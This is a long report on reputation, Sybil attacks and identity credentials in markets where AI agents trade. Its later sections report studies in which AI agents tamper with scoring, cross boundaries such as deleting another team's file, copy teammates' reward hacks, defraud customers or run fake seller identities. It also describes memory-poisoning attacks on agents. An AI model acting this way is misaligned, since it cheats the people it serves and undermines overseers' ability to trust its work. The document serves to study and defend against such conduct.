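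The cost of an attack also depends on how an agent uses the ranking. If the agent always buys from the top-ranked seller, the attacker has to pay for first place. If it picks among the top 25 by price, the attacker only has to spend $554 to get into that group and then offer a low price.

Large buyers are cheap targets relative to what they spend. The largest spent $12,612 in 90 days, and reaching first place on its list cost $291, about two days of its spending. A cheat that can take more than $291 before this buyer reacts makes a profit. Attacking many buyers at once costs even less per buyer, because one payment to a popular seller counts with all of that seller's customers.

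These figures may also overstate the attacker's loss. They include every payment to a known seller as a loss, but the attacker receives the service it paid for. If it needs the data anyway or can resell them, its fake customers cost it little.

### If a known seller is corrupt

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer has already paid. That is a strong assumption, because Anduin treats every payment as a sign of trust. A buyer that paid a seller once and received an empty file still has that seller among its starting points. Just over half of the links between buyers and sellers in the data are based on a single payment.

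Suppose a buyer has spent $10 with a seller that the attacker owns. The attacker creates 100 fake customers, and each pays $10 to this seller and $10 to a second one that the attacker wants to promote. All the money returns to the attacker, who loses only $3.40 in fees, at 1.7 cents a payment, plus the cost of moving money between wallets. Under summed or amplified flow, the promoted seller's score rises by $1,000, because these rules copy the buyer's $10 for each fake customer. Under plain flow it rises by only $10, because the buyer's payment limits it. Anduin's two most accurate rules therefore lose most of their protection when the assumption fails, while plain flow keeps its protection but predicts barely better than counting customers.

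The attack only works through a seller that has made real sales to the target. If the target had spent only one cent there, each fake would add less to the score than it cost in fees. But an attacker can run an honest service for a while, or buy one that already has customers.

A buyer can reduce the danger by removing any seller that has failed it and counting only sellers it has returned to. Ramji and colleagues also measured links by the number of different days on which a buyer paid a seller. This raised the share of correct predictions to 25.5%. It also forces an attacker to wait, though the researchers could not put a price on the delay.

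The ratings also don't protect buyers from an exit scam. The proof covers only sellers whose customers are all fake. A seller that has served real customers well for a year has earned its high score, and it still has that score when it stops delivering.

### Reserving trust for each payment

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed, uses flow as a spending limit instead of a ranking. It stores the network of trust in a blockchain contract and handles each payment in three steps:

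1. The buyer finds one or more routes to the seller with enough spare capacity to cover the payment.
2. The contract checks the routes, pays the seller and reserves the same amount on every link along the way, so that no other payment can use it.
3. The buyer reports the result. After a good report, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the amount paid. After a bad one, it removes the reserved capacity for good. If the buyer doesn't report before a deadline, the contract frees the capacity without adding a link.

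The reservation prevents the trap in the earlier example. The total amount that honest buyers have at risk with a group of fakes can never exceed the total capacity of the links into that group. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fakes to a network, this limit didn't change. Under two simple rules that based spending on total feedback, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold.

The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. Suppose a data seller has $10 of capacity and sells invented prices. If buyers must report bad work within an hour but take a day to notice it, the capacity comes back every hour and the seller can take $240 in a day. As with ratings, the protection depends on how well buyers can recognise bad work.

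A dishonest buyer can also earn links into the network by paying honest sellers, then file false complaints that destroy capacity between honest agents. If routes are limited to ten links, the buyer can destroy at most $8 of trust for every dollar it pays. In tests on a real network, the average stayed below $4. It can also tie up capacity by never reporting, then reserve that capacity again after the deadline.

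AgentValve costs 4 to 21 cents for a simple payment over one direct link and more for longer routes, so it suits the $400 software job but not one-cent data calls.

### Starting from chosen seeds

A buyer with no history has no known sellers, so Anduin can't rate anyone for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of vetted sellers. A single payment to one of them can produce the first ratings if that seller's other customers have also bought elsewhere.

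AgentValve relies on starting points called TrustRoots, which its proofs assume are honest. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot to any seller the root links to. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to receive a link of the same value. If it pays $50, buyers can have up to $50 at risk with it at once, and it can earn a higher limit by serving them well. Splitting the fee among many names doesn't raise the total limit.

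The draft *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) describes a system in which every agent keeps a chain of signed records, and both sides sign a record of each deal. Scoring starts from seeds, which are taken from a list of well-known identities. An agent's score is the product of three numbers, which reflect how much flow reaches it from the seeds, whether its records are intact, and how many different partners it has had. An agent with no flow from a seed scores zero, however long its history.

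The draft counts deals regardless of their value. When a seed sells an agent one cent's worth of data, the seed's signature creates a link to that agent, just as it would for a $50,000 purchase. An attacker could therefore buy trust with a thousand one-cent calls, which cost $10 in total. The formula also limits the flow figure to 1 and then divides it by 3, apparently by mistake, so no agent except a seed can score above one third.

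Iftode recommends using several seeds and changing them from time to time, because an attacker that takes over one can pass trust to its fake identities. Without seeds, the score shows only whether an agent's records are intact. A new name with no records gets the maximum score, so the draft reserves this mode for closed groups whose members have already proved who they are.

### Making vouchers pay

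An established agent can also help a newcomer by vouching for it. In Douceur's model, vouching is free, so an attacker's names can vouch for one another without limit. Seuken and Parkes point out that credit networks avoid this by making the agent that vouches pay. If agent B vouches for agent A, and A buys work from agent C, then B owes C the money and must recover it from A. An attacker that vouches for its own fakes only runs up debts to itself.

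AgentValve and TrustChain impose milder penalties. In AgentValve, a bad report reduces the capacity of every link on the route, so the agents in between may find it harder to trade, but the cheated buyer gets nothing back. In TrustChain, an agent can let another act on its behalf, and its own score falls to zero if the other commits fraud. Fraud here means signing two conflicting versions of a record, so taking the money and delivering nothing doesn't count.

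When an agent guarantees a newcomer, its promise to pay is worth only what the agent would lose by breaking it. Suppose an established agent's name is worth $12,000 more than a new one, and it guarantees ten newcomers for $5,000 each. If it secretly controls all ten, it can take $50,000 through them and abandon its name, losing only $12,000. Its guarantees should total no more than it would lose by abandoning its name, unless it also puts up a deposit.

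Honest vouchers will want payment for the risk. If one newcomer in 50 cheats, guaranteeing a $400 job costs the voucher $8 on average, so the seller of the software would have to give up at least $8 of its $20 profit. A voucher that knows the newcomer's work could charge less. That is an advantage over a flat entry fee, but only for newcomers who already know a voucher.

### Honest newcomers look like fakes

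Suppose the 1,000 names behind Dock are real customers who are delighted with Elm's service, but who joined the market recently and trade mostly with each other. The table of links would be the same, and Elm would still score $2. Maximum flow limits the score of everyone the buyer's contacts barely know, so it doesn't separate fakes from honest outsiders.

Zhang and colleagues measured how severe this limit can be. They built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 pairs, with payments of at most about $12. A chain of links connected every pair, but in 44 cases the links had too little capacity for the payment. Limits on the length and number of routes ruled out at least six more payments. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through under the same limits. A larger market may therefore exclude fewer honest traders. However,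 the simulation gave every agent the same number of outgoing links, while real newcomers have hardly any.

These systems also help established sellers stay ahead. Buyers find the sellers that their contacts already use and pay them, which strengthens the links that led to those sellers. In Ramji and colleagues' test, a seller with only one customer could not appear on anybody's list. An attack also benefits established sellers, because the fake customers have to buy from them.

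Relaxing the limit lets in more honest agents and more fakes. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off among resisting Sybil attacks, doing without a central authority and covering many kinds of contribution. Their algorithm, MeritRank, is the TrustChain draft's alternative to maximum flow. It sends thousands of random walks out from the seeds and scores each agent by how often the walks reach it. In the draft's version, a walk has a 15% chance of stopping at each step, so trust fades with distance instead of depending on the narrowest link. According to Iftode, this treats honest agents with few links better than maximum flow does, but it only reduces what fakes can gain and doesn't strictly limit it.

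A buyer can also set aside a small budget for sellers with no score, such as $2 of every $100 it spends. If one of these sellers delivers, the buyer adds it to its list of known sellers. As with other allowances for newcomers, fake sellers may use up the budget before honest newcomers get any of it.

All of this depends on buyers keeping the same wallet and letting others see what they buy. A company that gives its agent a new wallet for every purchase, so that competitors can't identify its suppliers, also loses the purchase history its ratings would be based on. If several agents share one wallet, their purchases mix, and each gets recommendations based partly on what the others needed.

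## Proving one fact without revealing who you are

A company that gives its agent a new wallet for every purchase may only want to hide its suppliers, but a seller can't tell that agent from a cheat escaping a bad record. The agent could remove the suspicion without giving its owner's name by proving that the owner has no other name on this market, that a licensed firm backs the agent, or that the market hasn't banned it.

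Friedman and Resnick proposed proving the first of these facts with a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each "arena", such as an auction site. People can still trade under ordinary names, but everyone cheats them. An honest trader therefore takes the special identifier, which commits it to one reputation. Newcomers no longer have to accept bad treatment before they are trusted, and there is no entry fee to keep out traders with little money.

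This reduces V_new, the profit a cheat can expect under a new name, to zero in the honesty condition. Suppose the server seller earns $1,500 a month under its good name and could earn $1,000 under a new one. Over two years, switching to a new name would cost it $12,000, but a ban it can't escape would cost it $36,000. That is still less than the $62,500 needed to protect the $50,000 purchase, so the buyer would also need escrow or a deposit.

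### How a blind signature hides the holder

An ordinary intermediary would know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick avoid this with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum had used for payments, as Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature goes through to the letter, but the signer never reads the letter. In software, the process has five steps:

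1. The trader creates a new pair of keys. The public key will be its pseudonym.
2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, then sends the result in a request signed under its true identity.
3. The intermediary checks that it hasn't already certified a pseudonym for this person in this arena, then signs the disguised key.
4. The trader removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on the real public key.
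5. Other traders check that signature and use the public key to check the trader's messages.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose the pseudonym is 5, and a signature is valid if its cube, divided by 33, leaves a remainder equal to the pseudonym. Only the intermediary knows that raising a number to the seventh power reverses the cubing. The trader picks 2 at random, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the intermediary the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The intermediary raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The trader divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the intermediary's secret by trial and error.

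The intermediary can still guess who holds a pseudonym if it appears right after someone requests one, so traders should wait a random time before using theirs. An issuer could also mark people by signing each request with a different key. In Porcelli's design, the holder's software prevents this by accepting only the key the issuer published for everyone.

Competing intermediaries would have to share lists of the people they had served. Otherwise, one person could get an identifier from each. Friedman and Resnick therefore expect a monopoly in each arena. They suggest auctioning the monopoly to a company that agrees to a fixed fee, a deadline for issuing identifiers and regular audits.

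### One tag for each market

Friedman and Resnick's trader needs a new certificate for every arena. With a modern anonymous credential, the holder registers once and can then produce a different tag for each market:

1. The issuer checks that the person has no credential yet and signs a secret number held in the person's wallet.
2. The wallet combines the secret with a market's name to compute a tag. The same market always gets the same tag.
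3. The wallet sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the market that the tag comes from a signed secret without revealing the secret.
4. If the holder cheats, the market blocks the tag.

Two markets that compare their records can't match the tags, so a ban in one market has no effect in the other. Porcelli describes SyRA, a scheme that creates such pseudonyms from an existing identity. In Porcelli's own ideal version, the tag also changes after a set period, and any ban on it would then lapse.

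The narrow ban protects privacy but weakens deterrence. An owner that earns equal profits on ten markets loses only a tenth of its profits when one bans it, and it can cheat once on each. Friedman and Resnick considered the same choice when they asked whether an arena should cover eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay or every auction site. A wider arena makes a bad record more damaging, but it also links activities that people want to keep separate. Their example is a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

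An agent can prove that a licensed firm backs it in a similar way. A regulator would sign a credential for each licensed firm, and the firm's agent would prove that it holds one without showing which. The European Union's age-verification system already applies this idea to proving that someone is above an age limit. The proof hides little if few qualify. If only three firms have a licence, a seller can probably guess which one is buying.

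Payments can also reveal what the credential hides. If an agent shows different tags to two markets but pays both from one x402 wallet, anyone can connect the tags through the public ledger.

### Tokens that limit how often someone can return

Porcelli also describes a simpler design that could use the digital identity wallets EU countries must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet shows a state-issued credential to an issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing their contents. The person's software spends one token per visit, and the website checks that nobody has spent it there before. The website learns only that some person vouches for the visitor.

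A website can't recognise a banned visitor who returns with another token, so the size of the quota matters. If a website accepts tokens from three issuers and each gives a person 100, that person can appear as 300 visitors. In the earlier example, twenty fake ratings raised a seller's average from 80 to 90, so only a much smaller quota, ideally one token per person, would protect ratings. The planned EU wallets can't yet enforce any quota per person, because users can delete the pseudonym the issuer uses to track their quota and create another.

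Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes credentials that a website can adjust as it learns how the holder behaves. An "anchor", such as a subscription service, gives its customer an endorsement. A "moderator" working for the website exchanges the endorsement for a credential that contains a hidden counter. On each visit, the moderator checks whether the counter is high enough and can raise or lower it, but never sees its value. To ban someone, the moderator withholds the updated credential.

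This proves that the holder isn't banned, and it doesn't give the holder a permanent tag. The moderator won't accept the same endorsement twice, but a banned holder may be able to return with a new one, so the ban's strength depends on how hard endorsements are to get. Mozilla suggests relying on things like phone numbers and paid subscriptions, which cost an attacker as much as anyone else. At $5 a subscription, though, 1,000 identities cost only $5,000. The moderator also can't see which anchor endorsed a newcomer, so it has to give all newcomers the same access it would give the weakest anchor's customers.

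### Making sure that each holder is a different person

A subscription shows that somebody paid, but one person can buy many subscriptions. Proof of personhood is evidence that a credential belongs to a human who has no other credential of the same kind.

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed using the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. Local groups would hold "pseudonym parties" on the same day every year. Each attendee would get a certificate and a hand stamp that lasts a few days, and the stamp would stop them from collecting a second certificate elsewhere. The certificate would allow one pseudonym on each online service, and a service that banned someone could keep them out until the next year's party.

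The organisers wouldn't ask for names, so they couldn't reveal any. But they would run the server that logs people in, so holders would have to trust them not to link one person's pseudonyms across services. Dishonest organisers could also print extra certificates for themselves. Ford and Strauss expected costs similar to those of elections, typically $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. A user proves to each service that they are a unique human, using a different tag in each context. Another project, Idena, asked people everywhere to pass tests at the same time, but Porcelli reports that some then rented out their keys.

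### Connecting an agent to its owner

Proof of personhood doesn't work for agents themselves, because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that an agent has no body, device or secret that ties it to a single lasting identity that is hard to clone. Developers therefore attach the proof to the agent's owner.

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their proof of being human to an agent. AgentKit works with x402, so a seller can learn that a unique human backs the buyer without learning who that person is (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). By October, World was offering agent verification alongside identity tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

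*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) sets out the technical design behind Mozilla's proposal. An agent can present its user's credential, and the website can't tell from the credential which of them is visiting. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access, and the user's other agents could too. Operators can avoid this by getting separate credentials for their agents, but a market then has to limit how many each operator can get.

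China has built a national system that hides the owners of AI agents from other traders but not from the state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people from organisations that run the system, describes how it divides the information. The Ministry of Public Security knows an owner's verified identity but not which agents they have. The State Information Center can link those agents to a coded reference, without knowing whom it stands for. A legal authority needs information from both bodies to identify an agent's owner.

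He and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not prevent abuse if the state compels both agencies to cooperate. They scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and give no measurements of the system in use. Businesses that require proof for each call can also recognise an agent each time it returns, without knowing its owner.

Linking every agent to an owner doesn't by itself stop Sybil attacks. If one owner registers 50 agents and other traders can't see that they share an owner, the agents can pose as 50 independent customers. To prevent this, a market has to limit the number of agents per owner or give all of an owner's agents the same tag.

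### The case for requiring a checked owner

Many companies and standards bodies want owners to identify themselves before their agents trade. Leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to He and colleagues. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, says every agent should have a lasting identity that shows who deployed it, stay within limits set by a human, and be traceable to a real person who can withdraw its authority. Otherwise, he argues, a merchant or bank can't distinguish a genuine purchase from one by a hijacked agent.

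Payment companies are already building such systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

That example comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government. It classifies both proof of personhood and linking agents to human owners as "foundational" controls against Sybil attacks. It cites Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. If a rating system could identify which agents shared an owner, it could ignore their praise for one another.

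A known owner also gives a victim someone to sue. He and colleagues argue that a damaged reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and that even a perfect record of an anonymous agent's actions doesn't provide a defendant. Bans and ratings don't solve either problem. Escrow and deposits can repay a victim, but only up to the amount held.

These arguments support different amounts of disclosure. A market needs only a shared tag to discount praise from 50 agents with one owner. A merchant trying to stop a hijacked agent needs proof that the agent's owner authorised the purchase, and the owner needs a way to cancel that authority. A lawsuit requires a name, but a court could obtain it after the harm, as in the Chinese system. For one-cent data calls, where nobody will sue, collecting names adds a privacy risk and little protection. Someone buying $50,000 worth of servers has a much better reason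 to ask for the seller's name.

### Privacy, exclusion and borders

Companies that collect identity data can misuse or lose it. Porcelli cites research on US states that require websites to check visitors' ages. One provider serves more than 60% of the websites that check ages, and it often asks for face photos, government documents and the address of the website. Whoever checks an agent's identity could similarly learn about its owner's suppliers and plans from its purchases.

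Some honest people can't meet identity requirements. Ford and Strauss point out that not everyone has a credit card, a phone, a home address or a nationality, while others hold several passports. Anonymous credentials can exclude people too. The rud.is blog post *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) warns that PACT would block security researchers, web archives and other legitimate visitors that have no relationship with an issuer. Mozilla answers that such visitors could still solve a visual puzzle or open an account. But Mozilla also reports that software now solves these puzzles better than people do, so attackers could get in the same way.

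Identity systems also work less well across borders. EU law requires each state-issued credential to be unique only within one member country. A market that accepts issuers from many countries will therefore let some people get several identities, while one that accepts only a few will shut out honest agents from everywhere else. He et al. predict that the agent economy will split along legal borders, because countries differ in whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. Requiring every agent to name its owner has the same problem, since a buyer in one country may be unable to check documents or enforce a judgment in another.

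### Rented and stolen credentials

Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identities. But Idena's rented keys suggest some will do it for money. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that World's credentials and rate-limited tokens provide their guarantees only if people can't resell or share them and automated agents can't generate them.

Porcelli points out that limiting each person to one identity per website still restricts the damage. Someone who rents theirs out gives up their own place on the site, and a thief gains only one identity per victim. But a person who never uses a market loses nothing by renting out their place on it. The rent then works like an entry fee for cheats, except that the money goes to the people who rented out their identities.

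Checking legal names doesn't solve this, because a cheat can pay somebody else to register as the owner. He et al. call such a person a straw principal, meaning a real person whom a court can find but who isn't the one responsible. The threat of prosecution may raise the price of renting an identity, especially if the straw principal lives where the victim can sue.

### What issuers can do

An issuer decides who can trade, and it can also cheat. If it secretly sells 10,000 extra credentials to one buyer, that buyer gets 10,000 identities on every market that accepts them. Markets can drop a dishonest issuer, but they have to detect the cheating first. This is harder in Mozilla's design, which protects privacy by hiding which issuer supplied each credential. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports to calculate how much abuse comes from each issuer without revealing any one user's issuer.

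A state that issues credentials can also withdraw them. In Porcelli's token system, losing a credential stops a person from getting new tokens, and their existing tokens soon expire. If the state also runs the token issuer, it can see who requests tokens, though not where they use them.

A market can reduce this power by accepting several issuers, but some people could then hold several identities. The rud.is post raises the concern that a few large companies would dominate anyway, since Cloudflare is developing the scheme with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. It adds that attackers could collect tokens in bulk, and that preventing this could mean going back to requiring approved hardware.

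All these schemes also depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

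It is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect any of the credentials described here. Anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could create unlimited identities, so markets should choose credentials with replaceable algorithms. Privacy is harder to repair, because an attacker who breaks the mathematics behind the tags might be able to link years of old records. Schlesinger and colleagues aim to protect users' privacy even against an attacker with a powerful quantum computer.

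### Quality and intent

Proof that a seller is one person doesn't show that its price records are accurate. Porcelli's system also lets a website show that a person vouches for it, but that person may not have written the content, and the content may be false. A licence shows that a firm met the regulator's requirements when it was licensed, but the firm's agent may still do poor work on a particular job.

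A credential doesn't reveal intent either. Someone planning a single large fraud can get one as easily as an honest trader if they have never cheated before. Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A one-per-person credential lets a market enforce a lasting ban, but someone still has to notice the bad data and prove who sent it.

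## Whether a record predicts what an AI agent will do next

A credential that limits an owner to one name makes a bad record harder to escape, but a good record helps buyers only if the agent keeps behaving as it did before. Human vendors usually behave consistently, whereas an AI agent's skills and habits depend on software that its owner can replace in seconds.

### What can change behind a name

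Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation doesn't work for agents built on language models. They describe such an agent as a combination of a model, instructions from its owner, a memory of notes from earlier jobs, tools such as a web browser, and code that connects them. The owner can change any of these and keep the same name and wallet. One name can also hide several agents that run different models.

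An agent can change without its owner's knowledge. Companies that host models regularly update them without notice, and an outsider can plant false notes in an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that did this with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries.

They conclude that agents lack four properties that reputation depends on:

- Identifiability means that others can tell which agent they are dealing with. A wallet address or a registered name identifies the container but not the model and instructions inside it.
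- Predictability means that past conduct is a guide to future conduct. An agent's behaviour can drift during ordinary conversations, change with an update, or differ between tests and real use.
- Credibility means that a good score is evidence of good conduct. An agent can build a score within hours through many tiny deals, then exploit it in one large deal.
- Rehabilitability means that punishment can improve the offender. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay fixed while it works. An agent that reads about its own punishment may write an apology, but the lesson disappears when someone clears its memory.

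On this view, ratings can be worse than no ratings, because high scores lead buyers to entrust more to agents even though the scores predict little about what those agents will do next. Hu and colleagues would instead rely on technical limits and constant monitoring.

### How far a change can shift conduct

Safety tests give a rough idea of how much an agent's behavior depends on its model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went live in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

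When Gray Swan tested models on assigned tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The tasks weren't trades, so these figures don't show how often each model would cheat a customer. They do suggest that an agent could behave very differently after its owner changed the model, even to another from the same company.

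Buyers would soon notice the largest of these changes. If an agent went from cheating on 0.8% of jobs to cheating on 62.8%, it would have a 95% chance of cheating at least once in the next three jobs. A change from 0.8% to 4% would be much harder to spot, because the agent would first cheat at about the 25th job on average. To show with 95% confidence that an agent cheats on no more than 0.8% of jobs, buyers would need about 373 honest jobs in a row. A seller of one-cent data calls can complete that many in seconds, but a seller of $400 programs might need years, and its model would probably change in the meantime.

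An agent's instructions also affect whether it cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. Strict warnings against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. An owner may therefore be able to change an agent's honesty by editing a paragraph of its instructions.

What an agent has recently seen can also change its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, recurring in 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

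Given these results, publishing a detailed complaint about how a seller cheated may teach other agents the method, even if the complaint clearly condemns the seller. A public record could instead give only the verdict and the amount lost.

### Whom a bad rating punishes

One objection to Hu and colleagues is that firms change too. A restaurant can replace its cooks and keep its name, and diners still find its reviews useful. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation works because people bear the consequences of its misconduct: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

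But most of today's agents have owners who can lose money too. The gains and losses in the honesty condition belong to whoever keeps the money. If bad ratings lose a software agent future jobs worth $20 each in profit, its owner bears that loss whether or not the agent minds. The owner also chooses the model. Switching to a cheaper model is a form of the sloppy work that saves the seller $300, and the threat of lost business can deter it in the same way.

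A threat can also deter an agent that has never been punished, because the agent can read the market's rules before a deal and work out that it would lose future business by cheating. If it cheats anyway, its owner can rewrite its instructions or replace its model, which may reform it more thoroughly than punishment reforms a person.

Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions on the owner work while the owner is identifiable and in control, but they expect such owners to become less common. As agents hire other agents, the person at the top may take the blame for decisions they barely understood. Some agents may have no owner at all, such as those launched by other agents or abandoned while still running. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal for a new kind of company, run by AI but owned by people, so that there would still be a responsible owner.

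But an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the agent will work well. A hosted model may suddenly get worse, or an attacker may take control of a trusted agent. The owner will lose business afterwards, but the first victims will have seen only a good record.

### Buying someone else's record

The owner behind a name can change too. In Steven Tadelis's 1999 model of the trade in names, sellers differ in ability, a firm's only asset is its name, and clients can't see when a name changes owners. Sellers buy and sell good names, but there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy them. If only good sellers bought them, clients would pay full price to anyone with a good name, and bad sellers would want one too, because they could collect that price until their own failures showed.

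In the server purchase, a cheat could outbid an honest buyer for the seller's good name. The name was worth $12,000 more than a new one to someone who planned to trade honestly, but a cheat who expected to use it to collect one $50,000 prepayment could offer almost $50,000. If customers never had more than $5,000 at risk with this seller in total, the cheat would offer at most $5,000, and an honest buyer could outbid them. Limits on prepayment therefore affect who buys a name as well as how much its owner can steal.

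ERC-8004 makes such sales easy because each identity is a transferable token. Xiong and colleagues describe how the contract clears the old payment address at each transfer. The ratings, however, are tied to the token's number, so the new owner receives them all.

Unlike Tadelis's clients, an agent can see these transfers on the public ledger, but it shouldn't assume that every transfer is a sale. An account linked to Nookplot, a platform that registers agents, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. A better rule is to ignore ratings from before an identity's latest transfer, which wouldn't affect identities transferred before anyone had rated them.

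An owner could get around this rule by selling the wallet's secret key instead of the token, but the buyer would risk the seller having kept a copy. Selling the company that owns the wallet avoids that risk, and the ledger doesn't record the sale.

### Agents that gossip

Experiments test more directly whether agents respond to reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a donation game. In each round, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No two agents met twice, so a donor could expect help only from others that had heard of its generosity. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own long-term payoff.

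In one version, only the two agents involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient sent everyone a written comment on the donor, choosing among five tones. The table gives the share of decisions in which agents donated when the game had no known end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
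| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, even though no model's weights changed during the game. This counts against the claim that agents can't respond to sanctions. The evidence is limited because each agent made only four donation decisions and the results for the bottom three models varied greatly between runs. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

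Agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly followed the incentives. When they knew which round would be the last, they rarely cooperated, even when gossip was possible, as game theory predicts. They also tended to cooperate less when future payoffs counted for less. A good record may therefore do little to restrain an agent whose owner has told it to make as much money as possible today.

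The form of the rating also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written comments with a 1 or a 0 without explaining what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply. Explaining them raised cooperation, but several models still cooperated less than with written comments. ERC-8004 has a similar weakness, since reviewers who use the same label score agents on different scales.

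Zhu and colleagues also added two liars that never donated, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less help to agents that kept refusing to donate. But the liars kept the same names throughout. If they had returned under new ones, the others would have had no experience to compare with their claims.

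### Agents that sell and agents that buy

Reputation worked less well among sellers that resemble car mechanics, who diagnose the fault and also sell the repair. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), selling agents that were not told to care about others tried to defraud customers and kept doing so over repeated dealings. Telling them to dislike unequal outcomes, or to value everyone's total gain, nearly eliminated dishonesty, but the agents told to dislike unequal outcomes sold customers more treatment than necessary.

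Reputation had no consistent effect on these sellers' honesty or on total welfare, and its benefits were less stable than in experiments with people. The customers' agents were also easy to exploit, because they bought whenever the price was low enough and didn't consider which treatment earned the seller the most. One likely reason for the contrast with the donation game is that each recipient there knew exactly what the donor had done, while a customer that can't tell whether a repair was necessary can't report accurately on the seller.

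*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested buyers against a cheat who used many names. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and the cheat controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. The cheat advertised poor cars as good ones and gave each name its own writing style. When a name's share of positive ratings fell below 30%, the cheat replaced it with a new name that started at 80%. All the sellers ran Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran one of three leading models.

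The cheat took less than 5% of all revenue with three names and between 10% and 17% with nine. The larger figure is still a small share for someone who controlled three quarters of the sellers, but the buyers kept it low partly by buying less. They made about six bids a round, down from about ten when the cheat had three names.

Buyers also didn't consistently act on the ratings, even though honest sellers kept almost perfect scores while the cheat's names fell to between 40% and 50%. Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the cheat's share of revenue by about 30% when it had six names. Karten and colleagues then trained a small model on the simulated market, and it outperformed the leading models they had tested.

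The experiment may understate the damage a cheat can do when names are easy to replace. A new name started with a score of 80%, so the cheat would have looked more trustworthy if it had replaced each name as soon as its score fell below that. The researchers also built the lying and the name changes into the cheat's role, so their results show how buyers cope with such an attack but not how often an agent would choose to attack this way.

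### What to attach a record to

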